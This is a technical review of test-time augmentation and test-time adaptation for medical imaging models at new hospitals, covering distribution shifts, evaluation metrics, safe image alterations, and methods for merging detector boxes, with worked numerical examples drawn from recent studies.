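# Test-time augmentation and test-time adaptation for medical image models in use at hospitals

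## Why a medical image model fails at a new hospital, and what can be changed without labels

A medical image model is a neural network that takes in a radiograph, a scan or a microscope slide and returns a finding, such as a probability of disease or the outline of a tumour. Developers train it on images from a few hospitals, with labels from radiologists, pathologists or written reports. Other hospitals then use it on images from patients, scanners and imaging protocols that were not in the training set, where it often makes more mistakes. Retraining it on labelled local cases would help, but expert labels are slow and expensive to get. A hospital that has just installed a model may have no labelled cases, though it does have a steady supply of unlabelled images.

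Two families of methods use only those images. Test-time augmentation leaves the model fixed, runs it on several altered copies of one image (mirrored, say, or slightly brighter) and merges the predictions. The original and each copy are called views. Test-time adaptation changes the image, the statistics inside the network, or the network's weights. Papers shorten both names to TTA, which causes much confusion. Both methods start from the source model, which is the model as its developers delivered it. The place where it is used is called the new site.

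### What the models return, and how researchers score them

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2022) sorts image analysis problems by whether the answer concerns the whole image, an object in it or single pixels. A classifier gives the whole image a score between 0 and 1 for each disease, and a threshold turns each score into a yes or a no. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two or, with more than two classes, the mean of the per-class sensitivities. The AUC (also called AUROC), which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

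Both measures can make a model look better than it is when disease is rare. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), a catalogue by 62 experts, illustrates this problem at length. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the model flags 9 of them along with 99 healthy people. Its balanced accuracy is 0.90, but only one in twelve of the people it flags is ill.

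Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. To compute the expected calibration error, one sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, compares the mean confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size n:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

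If a bin has a mean confidence of 0.8 and 60% of its predictions are correct, its gap is 0.2. A lower calibration error is better, but on a small test set even a perfectly calibrated model gets an error well above zero.

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, which yields an outline. The Dice coefficient measures the overlap between the predicted region A and the reference region B as 2|A∩B| / (|A|+|B|), from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. Two predictions with very different edges can have the same Dice coefficient, so many papers also report a boundary distance, HD95. This is the 95th percentile of the distances from each point on one outline to the nearest point on the other, which excludes the largest 5% so that one stray pixel doesn't determine the result.

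Dice does not reliably show whether a model has found every lesion. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* gives an example in which a prediction that finds all three structures in an image gets a lower Dice than a prediction that finds a single structure. Counting findings is a task for a detector, which returns boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a reference box of the same class enough, with overlap usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Adding boxes in order from highest to lowest score traces a curve of precision (the share of boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of real findings detected so far). Average precision is the area under this curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over the classes. mAP@50 requires an overlap of at least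 0.5, while mAP@50–95 averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and so gives tighter boxes a higher score.

### A measured loss

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on chest radiographs from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on other NIH patients, on 720 radiographs from Stanford Hospital and on 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi, using thresholds they had tuned at NIH. At Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, or about one detected case in 121, but its AUC for oedema stayed above 0.82.

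The two figures are compatible because AUC depends only on how the scores rank patients. Stanford patients with oedema still tended to score higher than patients without it, but nearly all of them scored below the threshold set at NIH. The second network, a vision transformer, detected no oedema at Stanford, but its sensitivity for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) rose from 0.495 to 0.700. In Hanoi the mean AUC of both networks rose, which Chapagai and colleagues attribute to cleaner reference labels.

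Other chest radiograph studies also show that a model can still rank cases well at a new hospital while its decisions get worse. The model in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) had a mean AUROC of 0.970 across 13 Thai hospitals, compared with 0.994 at its home site, but its sensitivity changed more than its AUROC did. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most models instead kept their sensitivity at outside hospitals and lost specificity. Ranking can also get worse. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026), five networks averaged an AUC of 0.913 on images from the same source as their training data and 0.702 on images from other sources.

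Segmentation also gets worse on outside scans. In *Post-Operative Glioma Segmentation via Loss Stabilization, Normalization and Subspace Attention* (Crisan and Borza, 2026), the least stable brain tumour model tested fell from a Dice of 0.88 to 0.73 on such scans, and its HD95 rose from 11.48 to 36.31 mm.

Performance losses vary widely among detectors. *FAD-YOLO*, which finds early lung cancers on CT, dropped only from an mAP@50 of 93.6% to 91.7% on an external test set. The surgical-tool detectors in *Real‐Time Tool Detection in Laparoscopic Datasets for Surgical Training in Low‐Resource Settings* lost about 20% of their mAP@50–95, and about 50% in the worst case, but they were moved from a training setting to live operations, which is a bigger change than moving between hospitals.

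de Souza (2026), in *Metric discordance under MIDOG++ domain shift*, trained a detector of dividing cells on six tumour groups and tested it on a seventh, rotating through all seven. (Cells are tiny, so matching went by the distance between centres instead of overlap.) F1, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.531 to 0.794. The design includes no score on familiar tumours, so it shows how uneven performance is and cannot show how much the move cost. One group, canine lymphoma, looks a lot like the oedema case. The detector's mean confidence there was 0.26 although 44% of its boxes were correct, and at the fixed threshold of 0.5 it counted only 41% as many dividing cells as the experts had marked.

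### Three kinds of shift

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) distinguishes five ways the relation between an image, X, and its label, Y, can differ across hospitals. Three broader kinds of difference are enough for the methods discussed here.

In an appearance shift, technically called covariate shift, the images look different but the relation between their content and the diagnosis, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) describes a clear case in a model that recognises from a slide how the laboratory preserved the tissue. Its accuracy was 89% on slides from its home hospital's Leica scanner, 81% on slides from another model of Leica scanner, 56% on slides from a Philips scanner in Augsburg and 50% on slides from a 3DHISTECH scanner in Regensburg. Scanner and hospital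 changed together, so the scanner may not explain the whole drop, but accuracy fell much further on the other manufacturers' scanners than on the second Leica.

Prevalence shift is a change in how common each disease is, P(Y), while diseased and healthy patients each look as they did before. The training data in *Multiple Myeloma Lesion Segmentation on Whole-Body Diffusion-Weighted Imaging* (2026) included only one patient without lesions. The external cohort, from a hospital in Tianjin, included far more patients without lesions, and every method did worse on it.

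A pure prevalence shift does not change sensitivity, specificity or AUC, because the distribution of scores stays the same among patients with the disease and among those without it. It does change the probability of disease at a given score. If a model calibrated at a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease gives an image a score of 0.5, then by Bayes' rule the image has multiplied the odds of disease by nine. At a hospital where 1% have the disease, the same image implies a probability of about 0.08.

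This helps explain the Stanford result. Oedema was present on about 2% of the NIH test radiographs and 17% of the Stanford ones, but that difference in prevalence alone cannot account for the fall in sensitivity from 0.424 to 0.008. Either the images of oedema looked different or the label "oedema" meant something different, and both are plausible. Of the Stanford radiographs with a recorded projection, 84% were front-to-back, the usual view for patients too ill to stand, compared with 38% at NIH. The NIH labels came from text mining of reports, while the Stanford labels came from a consensus of radiologists.

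That last difference is an example of the third kind, a change in what the label means, where two hospitals would label the same image differently. Castro and colleagues give the example of centres with different grading scales, or with trainees labelling at one and senior radiologists at the other. In *Deep EM with Hierarchical Latent Label Modelling for Multi-Site Prostate Lesion Segmentation* (2026), models performed tolerably when the training data included images from the test hospital and much worse when it did not. The paper attributes this to the models having largely learned each hospital's habits in drawing the contours.

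Moving a model to a new hospital tends to combine several kinds of shift. In *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators for semi-supervised breast cancer patch classification*, the classifiers' AUC fell by 0.107 and 0.080 at an unseen institution. The scanner, staining and annotation protocol had all changed, and the study could not separate their effects.

### What unlabelled images can reveal

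Appearance and prevalence shifts can be detected from unlabelled images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure to tell them apart. The procedure first compares new images with a reference set from validation, using the distribution of the model's outputs and features from a second network trained without labels. If either differs, it estimates the new prevalence from the outputs and resamples the reference set to match. If a difference in features then disappears, this points to a prevalence shift. If the difference persists, appearance has changed, and a further check on the outputs shows whether prevalence has changed too.

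Comparing a model's outputs catches different shifts from comparing image features. With 250 mammography exams, the outputs revealed only 25% of scanner changes, while features from any trained network revealed at least 80%. With 500 test images, the whole procedure correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time on average, and scanner shifts 89%. It needed 1,000 images to reach the same 85% on mixed shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues knew the right answer each time because they produced these shifts by resampling public datasets, which are tidier than a live hospital feed.

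Identifying the type of shift matters because the wrong correction can do harm. For example, adjusting the outputs for a new prevalence when the scanner is what actually changed can badly damage calibration.

A test that uses only images cannot detect a change in what the label means. If two hospitals have identical images but different rules for labelling them, the images will not show the difference. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution other than recalibrating the labels or annotating some cases again.

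### From scanner to report

For each patient whose oedema the model missed, the X-ray machine's software turned the exposure into a picture, and a preprocessing step resized it and rescaled its brightness. A test-time method can first act at this stage, by making the picture look more like the training images or by producing several views of it.

The picture then passes through the network's layers. Many of them rescale their features with normalisation statistics, means and variances that date from training, and a method can substitute values from the new site. It can also change the weights θ, the numbers that training set. With no label to compare against, it needs a loss L that it can compute from the image x alone, for instance how unsure the prediction is, and takes a small step of size η to reduce it:

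$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x;\theta)$$

At the far end are the outputs. A detector usually produces several boxes for one finding and cleans them up by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes boxes that overlap it strongly. Here, too, test-time augmentation merges the predictions from its K views. *FleXray* (2026), a system that segments X-ray images, uses 16 views and averages them. For a single model f the formula is

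$$\hat{y}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}T_k^{-1}\bigl(f(T_k(x))\bigr)$$

where T is the alteration and T⁻¹ undoes it, since an outline drawn on a mirrored image has to be mirrored back before it can join the others. A classifier's score has no position and needs no such step. Merging is no guarantee of improvement: Medeiros (2026) found in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* that it often lowered accuracy.

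The final steps are the threshold and then the report. In the Stanford example, the threshold was the part that no longer fitted. Choosing a good new threshold usually requires labelled local cases, so a method without labels mostly has to change the scores instead.

### How adaptation differs from retraining

Several older methods also start from a trained model or from images of the new site. *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two that need more than unlabelled images. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on labelled local cases. Joint training combines the original training data with images from the new site, not all of which need labels, but privacy rules often prohibit moving the original data. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) also distinguishes test-time adaptation from source-free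 adaptation, which needs neither labels nor the original data but collects all the new site's images and adapts the model before the first prediction. Test-time adaptation adapts the model while it predicts, using the images that have arrived so far.

Methods differ in whether they keep their changes to the model after each patient. Some return to the source model, so a bad update can harm only one patient, but the method has only that patient's images to learn from. *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* (2025) shows that this can be enough, at least for breast MRI, where one scan supplies slices in three directions. Other methods keep their changes, which lets them learn from many patients. However, errors can also accumulate, and each patient's result depends on the patients who came before.

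### What the methods take for granted

Most test-time adaptation methods, by Xiao and Snoek's account, assume an appearance shift and nothing else. In a hospital that comes down to four conditions:

- The task is the same. A model that outlines whole tumours will not learn from unlabelled scans that the new site wants only the enhancing part.
- The classes are the same. Benchmarks arrange this in advance, as Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*; a hospital cannot keep out a disease that the model has never met.
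- The source model is still mostly right, because many methods learn from its own predictions. With rare diseases this is slippery. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues between 47% and 66% of positive calls were wrong, even though a model that says "no" to nearly everyone is right about most patients.
- The patients arrive in a representative stream. A morning of intensive-care radiographs is not a sample of the hospital, and a method that takes its statistics from that morning will treat severe illness as the local normal.

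## Running the model on altered copies of a patient's image

A hospital can use test-time augmentation with almost any model, even a commercial product whose inner workings it cannot see, because the method only requires running the model several times. Most of the work is choosing suitable alterations and mapping boxes or outlines back to the original image.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, give a justification for the method. A scan is one of many images that the scanner could have taken of the same patient, who might have lain at a slightly different angle, and the random noise would have been different each time. They write the observed image X as

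$$X = T_\beta(X_0) + e$$

where X₀ is an underlying image, T is a change of position, orientation or size with parameters β, and e is noise. Nobody knows β and e for a given scan. The method therefore draws many plausible values, undoes each of them, runs the model and merges the predictions. What counts as plausible depends on the examination. A fetal brain can point in any direction in an MRI slice, so Wang and colleagues drew rotation angles from the full circle.

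### Mapping boxes and outlines back

For a detector, mapping back means converting coordinates. In an image of width W, a horizontal flip moves a point from x to W − x, and flipping again undoes it. A box has a left edge x₁ and a right edge x₂, which change places:

$$(x_1,\,x_2)\;\rightarrow\;(W-x_2,\;W-x_1)$$

Resizing an image from width W to width W′ multiplies every x-coordinate by W′/W, so undoing it multiplies them by W/W′. The y-coordinates scale with height in the same way. When a view combines several changes, the software has to undo them in reverse order. Suppose it shrinks a radiograph from 2,000 to 1,000 pixels wide and then mirrors it, and the detector finds a nodule between x-coordinates 850 and 890. Undoing the flip at the smaller width gives 110 to 150, and undoing the resize gives 220 to 300.

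Small mistakes are easy to make when flipping box positions. Facebook's *Source code for fvcore.transforms.transform*, part of a widely used detection library, includes a warning that coordinates, which run from 0 to W in an image W pixels wide, flip to W − x. Pixel numbers run from 0 to W − 1, so they flip to W − 1 − x. Confusing the two moves a box by one pixel, which is trivial for a lung but reduces the overlap (intersection over union) for a nodule ten pixels wide from 1 to 0.82.

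Rotation is a bigger problem for detectors, because their boxes are always upright. If a view is rotated by 15 degrees, the detector draws a tight upright box around a round lesion in that view. To map the box back, the software turns its four corners by 15 degrees the other way and draws a new upright box around them. The new box has 1.5 times the area of the tight one, and the overlap between the two is 0.67. At 45 degrees the area doubles and the overlap falls to 0.5, the minimum for a correct detection under mAP@50. Flips and quarter turns leave the box tight. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) reports the same problem in training a breast cancer detector, where rotating or shearing an image can stretch a box well beyond the lesion unless there is a pixel-level outline to redraw it from. The developers also avoided distorting images much at test time.

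Outlines are transformed back as whole images, which avoids the problem with corners. When a class map is resized, each pixel must take the class of its nearest neighbour, because averaging class 1 and class 3 would produce class 2, which may be a different organ. Changes in brightness or noise don't move anything in the image, so they need no inverse.

### Which alterations are safe

A safe alteration leaves the right answer unchanged, or changes it in a known way, and produces an image the model can still handle. Tissue slides have no natural "up", so *Test Time Augmentation (TTA)*, the manual for the popular image-altering library Albumentations, lists all eight combinations of quarter turns and reflections as standard for them. For CT and MRI, the manual bases the choice on the task.

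Mirroring is risky wherever the left and right sides of the body differ. According to *TotalSegmentator* (2022), the model of that name, which outlines organs on CT, was trained without mirrored images because they made it confuse left structures with right ones. In *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS*, Rassekh (2026) ran TotalSegmentator on 180 abdominal CT scans and on their mirror images, flipped the outlines from the mirror images back, and compared the two sets.

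The model labeled each kidney left or right according to the side of the image it was on. After the output was mapped back to the original image, every kidney voxel (a 3D pixel) that the model had found in both runs had opposite labels in the two runs. The mean Dice between the runs was 0.00 for the spleen, 0.36 to 0.40 for the liver and about 0.97 for the spinal cord. CADS, another group's model, gave similar results for these abdominal organs on 120 of the scans.

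Software can correct the kidney labels by swapping left and right when it maps the outlines back. The spleen is harder to correct. In a scan that Rassekh shows, both models labelled the mirrored liver as spleen and the mirrored spleen as liver, so merging the original and mirrored views would combine conflicting labels for both organs. The Dice score here measures agreement between two runs of a model, without an expert outline, and both models were trained without mirroring. Flips are much safer for *FleXray*, which was trained on mirrored images and gives the left and right thigh bones the same label, so its output does not distinguish the two sides.

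Rotations can destroy cues about posture. When a patient stands for a chest radiograph, loose fluid sinks to the bottom of the chest, and any air above it meets the fluid at a horizontal line. A quarter turn puts the fluid where it could not have collected. Small tilts are less of a worry. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Does image resolution impact chest X-ray based fine-grained Tuberculosis-consistent lesion segmentation?*, rotated radiographs by at most five degrees, about the tilt of a patient standing slightly crooked.

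Changes in brightness are especially harmful in CT, because its pixel values are measurements. The Hounsfield scale sets air at −1,000 and water at 0. Brain tissue measures roughly 30 to 40 units and fresh blood roughly 60 to 80, so adding 30 units to a head scan makes healthy brain look about as dense as a haemorrhage. The harm also depends on the range of values the model receives. In *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) clipped head scans to between −50 and 150 units for a haemorrhage model, and chest scans to between −1,000 and 1,000 for a model that detects clots in the lung arteries. After rescaling, a brightness change of 15% of the range is 30 units for the head model and 300 for the chest model. Ordinary radiographs have no such fixed scale, and *FleXray* even swaps black and white in about half of its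 altered views, as it did in training.

Besides scaling, rotating and shearing the CT volumes, Le and colleagues imitated scanner effects by adding noise, motion blur and undersampling, which imitates a scan made from less data. They used three strengths of each alteration, and a radiologist reviewed these for plausibility. The medium level of undersampling corresponds to about half the radiation dose. The geometric alterations show how much a prediction depends on the patient's position, and the scanner effects show how much it depends on image quality. Adding noise with a mean of zero also preserves a tissue's average CT value, unlike changing the brightness.

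However, these simulated acquisition changes only make an image worse. If the new site's scans are already noisier than the training scans, adding noise makes every altered copy even less like the images the model was trained on.

### What averaging can repair

Suppose that the score from each view has variance s², and that the errors of any two views have correlation r. The variance of the mean of M views is then

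$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M^2}\Bigl[Ms^2+M(M-1)\,r s^2\Bigr]=s^2\left[r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right]$$

All the views come from one patient, one scanner and one model, so their errors tend to be similar. With s² = 0.04 and r = 0.7, averaging eight views reduces the variance from 0.04 to only 0.0295. If the errors were independent (r = 0), it would fall to an eighth, or 0.005. With r = 0.7, an unlimited number of views would reduce the variance to 0.028, and two views achieve half of that reduction, bringing it to 0.034.

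Averaging does not reduce an error that all views share. If the model scores every view of a patient 0.2 too low, the average is also 0.2 too low. This matters at a new hospital because a shift in image appearance affects the original image and all its copies. At Stanford, nearly all the patients with oedema scored below the threshold, and averaging mirrored or slightly tilted copies of their radiographs would probably have left their scores below it.

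The alterations can also introduce bias. If the model is systematically less accurate on altered images than on originals, using more altered copies makes its answer more stable but does not correct the error.

### When accuracy fell

This seems to have happened in the experiments by Medeiros (April 2026), which used three public datasets from the MedMNIST collection: colorectal tissue under the microscope (nine classes), skin lesions (seven) and blood cells (eight). The images are in colour but measure only 28 by 28 pixels. The four models ranged from logistic regression, with about 20,000 parameters, to ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 11 million.

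Medeiros ran each model on 1 to 100 altered views. The main set of alterations included flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. With 50 views, accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Each cell in the table shows the accuracy on the unaltered image, followed by the accuracy after averaging 50 altered views.

| Model | Colorectal tissue | Skin lesions | Blood cells |
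|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.513 → 0.460 | 0.673 → 0.669 | 0.747 → 0.671 |
| Two-layer network | 0.504 → 0.499 | 0.684 → 0.684 | 0.795 → 0.707 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.881 → 0.596 | 0.757 → 0.732 | 0.945 → 0.798 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.870 → 0.554 | 0.742 → 0.758 | 0.957 → 0.857 |

Three of the eleven losses are smaller than one percentage point, and one of those rounds to zero. But the convolutional networks lost between 10 and 32 points on tissue and blood cells. Majority voting and weighting by confidence did about as badly as plain averaging, so the merging rule did not cause the losses.

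Medeiros writes in the abstract that the harm grows with the number of views, but reports in the results section that performance drops sharply at first and then partly recovers. Replacing the original image with a single altered copy lowered ResNet-18's score on the tissue images by about 43 points, while using 50 views lowered it by 31.6 points. One would expect this pattern if averaging removed random error but left the bias from the alterations.

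The views in the main experiment did not include the original image. With the original added to a single altered view, the small convolutional network lost 8.6 points on tissue instead of 37.0, and ResNet-18 lost 2.6 points on blood cells instead of 21.1. Adding it helped less at ten views, where the original has only about a tenth of the weight. ResNet-18 still lost 7.2 points on blood cells, compared with 9.2 without the original.

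Changing only brightness, contrast and blur lowered accuracy less than geometric changes, which move pixels around. On blood cell images with 25 views each, ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of 0.901 with these intensity changes, 0.881 with geometric changes and 0.854 with both, all well below the 0.957 it achieved on the unaltered images.

Medeiros attributes the large losses mainly to the normalisation statistics, which the convolutional networks had computed from unaltered training images and which do not fit altered ones. Recomputing the statistics from altered images cut ResNet-18's loss on blood cells to 1.3 points at ten views, but made the losses on tissue worse. Normalisation cannot explain all the losses, since logistic regression and the two-layer network have no normalisation layers and still lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells.

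Two features of the experiment probably made the method look worse than it would in a hospital. The models had trained only on unaltered images, so they had never had to classify flipped or rotated ones, although flipping or rotating a blood cell doesn't change its class. The images were also only 28 pixels wide. Rotating an image by 15 degrees mixes neighbouring pixels, and each pixel is 3.6% of the width of these images, compared with 0.05% of a radiograph 2,000 pixels wide. Medeiros acknowledges that larger images and pretrained networks might give better results.

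### Gains on larger images

Wang and colleagues did find gains on MRI scans with pixels of about 1 mm. On slices from 16 fetuses, using 20 views raised the Dice score of a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, from 0.919 to 0.929. On 3D scans of 50 patients with brain tumours, using 40 views raised the Dice score of a 3D U-Net from 0.884 to 0.894. Using more views brought no further improvement in either case.

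They also trained the same networks without altered images, as Medeiros had, and these gained slightly more from the method. The fetal U-Net went from 0.903 to 0.916, nearly matching the network trained on altered images and run once on the original. Training only on unaltered images therefore does not by itself make the method harmful. The more important difference may be image size, or that these networks outline structures instead of choosing a class, but no study here separates the two.

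The evidence from radiographs is weaker. Rajaraman and colleagues used a model to outline tuberculosis lesions on radiographs reduced to 256 by 256 pixels, about a tenth of their original width. They tested eight snapshots of the model, saved at different points in its training. Adding slightly shifted, tilted or mirrored views to the original raised every snapshot's overlap with the experts' outlines, by 0.002 to 0.011. With only 57 test images, the confidence intervals extended about 0.13 in either direction. The eight results are also far from independent, because the snapshots came from one training run, and part of the gain may come from new thresholds chosen along with the views.

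*FleXray* also works at 256 by 256 pixels, but its test is closer to the situation of a new hospital because all eight test datasets came from outside its training data. Using 16 views raised the Dice of a single network by just 0.004. The network also marked fewer structures that could not be in the imaged part of the body, 2.35 per image instead of 3.64, and Dice does not capture most of this improvement.

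Running five separately trained networks once each reduced the same figure further, to 1.43, with fewer than a third as many runs. This fits the variance formula, since different networks are less likely to make the same mistakes than one network run on 16 versions of an image. A hospital that has bought only one model can't use this method.

Extra views with learned weights improved the calibration of Le and colleagues' CT classifiers but did not make them better at ranking patients. For lung clots, the AUC was 0.651 without the extra views and 0.635 with one of the weighting schemes. The test scans came from the same datasets as the training scans, so the experiment did not test performance at a new site.

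The results above do not justify saying that the improvement on medical images is "almost always positive", as Albumentations says of competitions. The case for the method is strongest when the model was trained with the same alterations, the images are of reasonable size, and the original is always among the views. A hospital using a commercial product often does not know which alterations the developers used in training. It would need to compare the model's accuracy with and without the extra views on some labelled local cases, as both Medeiros and Albumentations recommend.

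### The cost in computing time

Each view requires another full run of the model. In an Albumentations test on everyday photographs, the model ran about 2.8 times slower with two views, 6.3 times slower with five and 8.8 times slower with ten. Accuracy rose from 71.19% with one view to 71.91% with two, 72.70% with five and 73.12% with ten, so the later views added more running time for each point gained.

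The delay is usually tolerable for radiographs. Running all five of *FleXray*'s networks on a graphics processor takes 74.2 milliseconds per image, or 1.24 seconds with 16 views. CT volumes take longer: in Rassekh's tests, the full-resolution version of TotalSegmentator took about 160 seconds to process a scan and its mirror image. At that rate, eight views would take more than ten minutes, which is too long for a patient with a suspected brain haemorrhage but acceptable for a treatment plan due the next day.

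## Merging boxes from several copies into one finding

A detector can return a different number of boxes for each copy of an image, so software can't just average its outputs as it would a classifier's scores. Once the boxes are mapped back to the original image's coordinates, one lesion may have five boxes around it and a neighbouring lesion only one. The software has to work out which boxes show the same finding, where to draw the merged box and what score to give it. The score has the largest practical effect, because a finding that scores below the threshold is not shown to the radiologist.

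### Deleting duplicates or averaging them

Most detectors already apply one merging rule, non-maximum suppression, within each image. Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Object Detection With One Line of Code*, describe it as a loop that runs separately for each class:

1. Move the box with the highest score from the list to the results.
2. Delete every remaining box that overlaps it by more than a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.
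3. Repeat until the list is empty.

The surviving box keeps its own edges and its own score, whatever the other views returned. Suppression can also delete a real finding that lies close to a higher-scoring one. To avoid this, Bodla and colleagues proposed soft suppression, which lowers the score of an overlapping box instead of deleting the box. If o is the overlap between box i and the selected box, the score s changes in one of two ways:

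$$s_i\leftarrow s_i\,(1-o_i)\ \ \text{if } o_i\ge N_t \qquad\text{or}\qquad s_i\leftarrow s_i\,e^{-o_i^2/\sigma}$$

In the linear version, boxes that overlap by less than the threshold Nₜ keep their scores. The Gaussian version has no threshold and lowers scores smoothly, at a rate that depends on σ. On everyday photographs, soft suppression raised the mAP@50–95 of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, from 24.4% to 25.5%.

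Both rules select boxes and never combine them. Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva (2019), in *Weighted boxes fusion*, proposed averaging them instead:

1. Pool the boxes from all N views and sort them by score.
2. Compare each box in turn with the merged boxes formed so far. If it overlaps one of them by more than 0.55, it joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new group.
3. After each addition, recompute the merged box. Its edges are averages weighted by score, and its score is the plain mean of the scores in the group.
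4. At the end, lower the score of every group that has fewer boxes than there are views.

For a group of T boxes, the final left edge and score are

$$x=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{T}s_i x_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{T}s_i},\qquad s=\frac{\min(T,N)}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}s_i$$

and the other three edges follow the same formula as the left one. The cap on T matters when one view contributes two boxes to a group. Solovyev and colleagues also tried the penalty without the cap and found little difference.

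Fusion usually combines boxes across views after suppression has filtered them within each view. When Solovyev and colleagues instead switched off a detector's own suppression and fused its 500 raw boxes per image, they got an mAP@50 of 0.4532, compared with 0.4902 for suppression. They blame the many low-scoring wrong boxes in the raw output, which suppression filters out better.

### A lesion found in three of four views

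Suppose a hospital runs a detector on four views of a radiograph, and three of them yield a box around the same lesion. The left and right edges are at 100 and 140, 104 and 146, and 98 and 138, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The top and bottom edges agree. The overlaps are all above 0.7, so each rule treats the boxes as one finding. Fusion gives

$$x_1=\frac{0.9\cdot100+0.6\cdot104+0.3\cdot98}{1.8}=101.0,\qquad x_2=\frac{0.9\cdot140+0.6\cdot146+0.3\cdot138}{1.8}\approx141.7$$

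The mean score is 0.6, and the penalty for the missing view multiplies it by 3/4, giving 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, the lesion is left out of the report. Non-maximum suppression keeps the first box unchanged, from 100 to 140 with a score of 0.9. Linear soft suppression also keeps that box, along with two others whose scores are reduced to 0.13 and less than 0.01.

The two main rules can even rank findings in opposite orders, as the final scores for three possible findings show:

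| Boxes from the four views | Score after suppression | Score after fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Three boxes, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| One box, with a score of 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Four boxes, each with a score of 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

At a threshold of 0.5, suppression reports all three findings. Fusion reports only the one whose boxes all had middling scores.

When no view contributes more than one box, the penalty makes the fused score equal to the sum of the box scores divided by the number of views, as if each view without a box had returned one with a score of 0. This assumption is reasonable if the detector exports even its weakest boxes. But if it discards everything below 0.5, a missing box may have scored as high as 0.49. In the example, a fourth box with that score would have raised the fused score from 0.45 to 0.57, and the lesion would have stayed in the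 report.

A view may also lack a box because it does not show the lesion, for example after cropping. *Retina U-Net* (Jaeger, Kohl and colleagues, 2018) allows for this in weighted box clustering, a similar rule for lesions on CT and MRI, published a year before weighted boxes fusion. Its penalty for missing boxes counts only the views that covered that position. The rule also gives more weight to larger boxes, boxes near the centre of the image patch and boxes that overlap the highest-scoring one well. If the weights are equal and all four views cover the lesion, the rule gives 0.45 in the example, the same as weighted boxes fusion.

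### Small lesions and false alarms

Fusion is especially likely to lose small lesions. The detector may find a lesion that spans few pixels at full size but miss it in a reduced copy, so fewer views contribute a box. A shift of a few pixels also greatly reduces the overlap between small boxes. Suppose that all four views find a 10-pixel nodule with a score of 0.8, but two of them place the box 4 pixels further right. The boxes in the two positions overlap by only 0.43, which is below the fusion threshold of 0.55, so fusion forms two groups of two boxes, each with a final score of 0.4. At a score threshold of 0.5, the nodule disappears although every view found it. Suppression at an overlap threshold of 0.5 would keep two boxes with scores of 0.8, one of which would count as a false alarm.

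A lower matching threshold solves this problem when lesions are well apart, but it can merge separate lesions when they touch. *Deep Learning in Diabetic Foot Ulcers Detection* (Yap, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that merged boxes overlapping by as little as 0.30, because several wounds on one foot are usually clearly separate. *Detection and Classification of (Pre)Cancerous Cells in Pap Smears* (2026) used a fusion threshold of 0.7 to avoid merging neighbouring cells, whose nuclei often overlap.

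Suppression accumulates false alarms from all the views, because it keeps a high-scoring box even if only one view produced it. Fusion lowers the score of a false alarm that appears in a single view, but does little about one that appears in every view. For example, a malformed toenail that looks like an ulcer, one of the errors that Yap and colleagues list, will probably still look like an ulcer in a mirrored photograph.

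### What medical detectors gained and lost

Suppression across views found more lesions but also raised more false alarms in *Automated Detection and Ordinal Severity Grading of Periapical Lesions on Panoramic Radiographs* (Oztekin, Katar and colleagues, 2026). The detector looks for bone loss around the tips of tooth roots, and the test set contained 985 such lesions. Oztekin and colleagues used three views: the full-size image, a mirrored copy at 0.83 of the size and a copy at 0.67. At a fixed threshold of 0.30, lesions found rose from 745 to 812 and false alarms rose from 255 to 497, which is 3.6 extra false alarms for each extra lesion.

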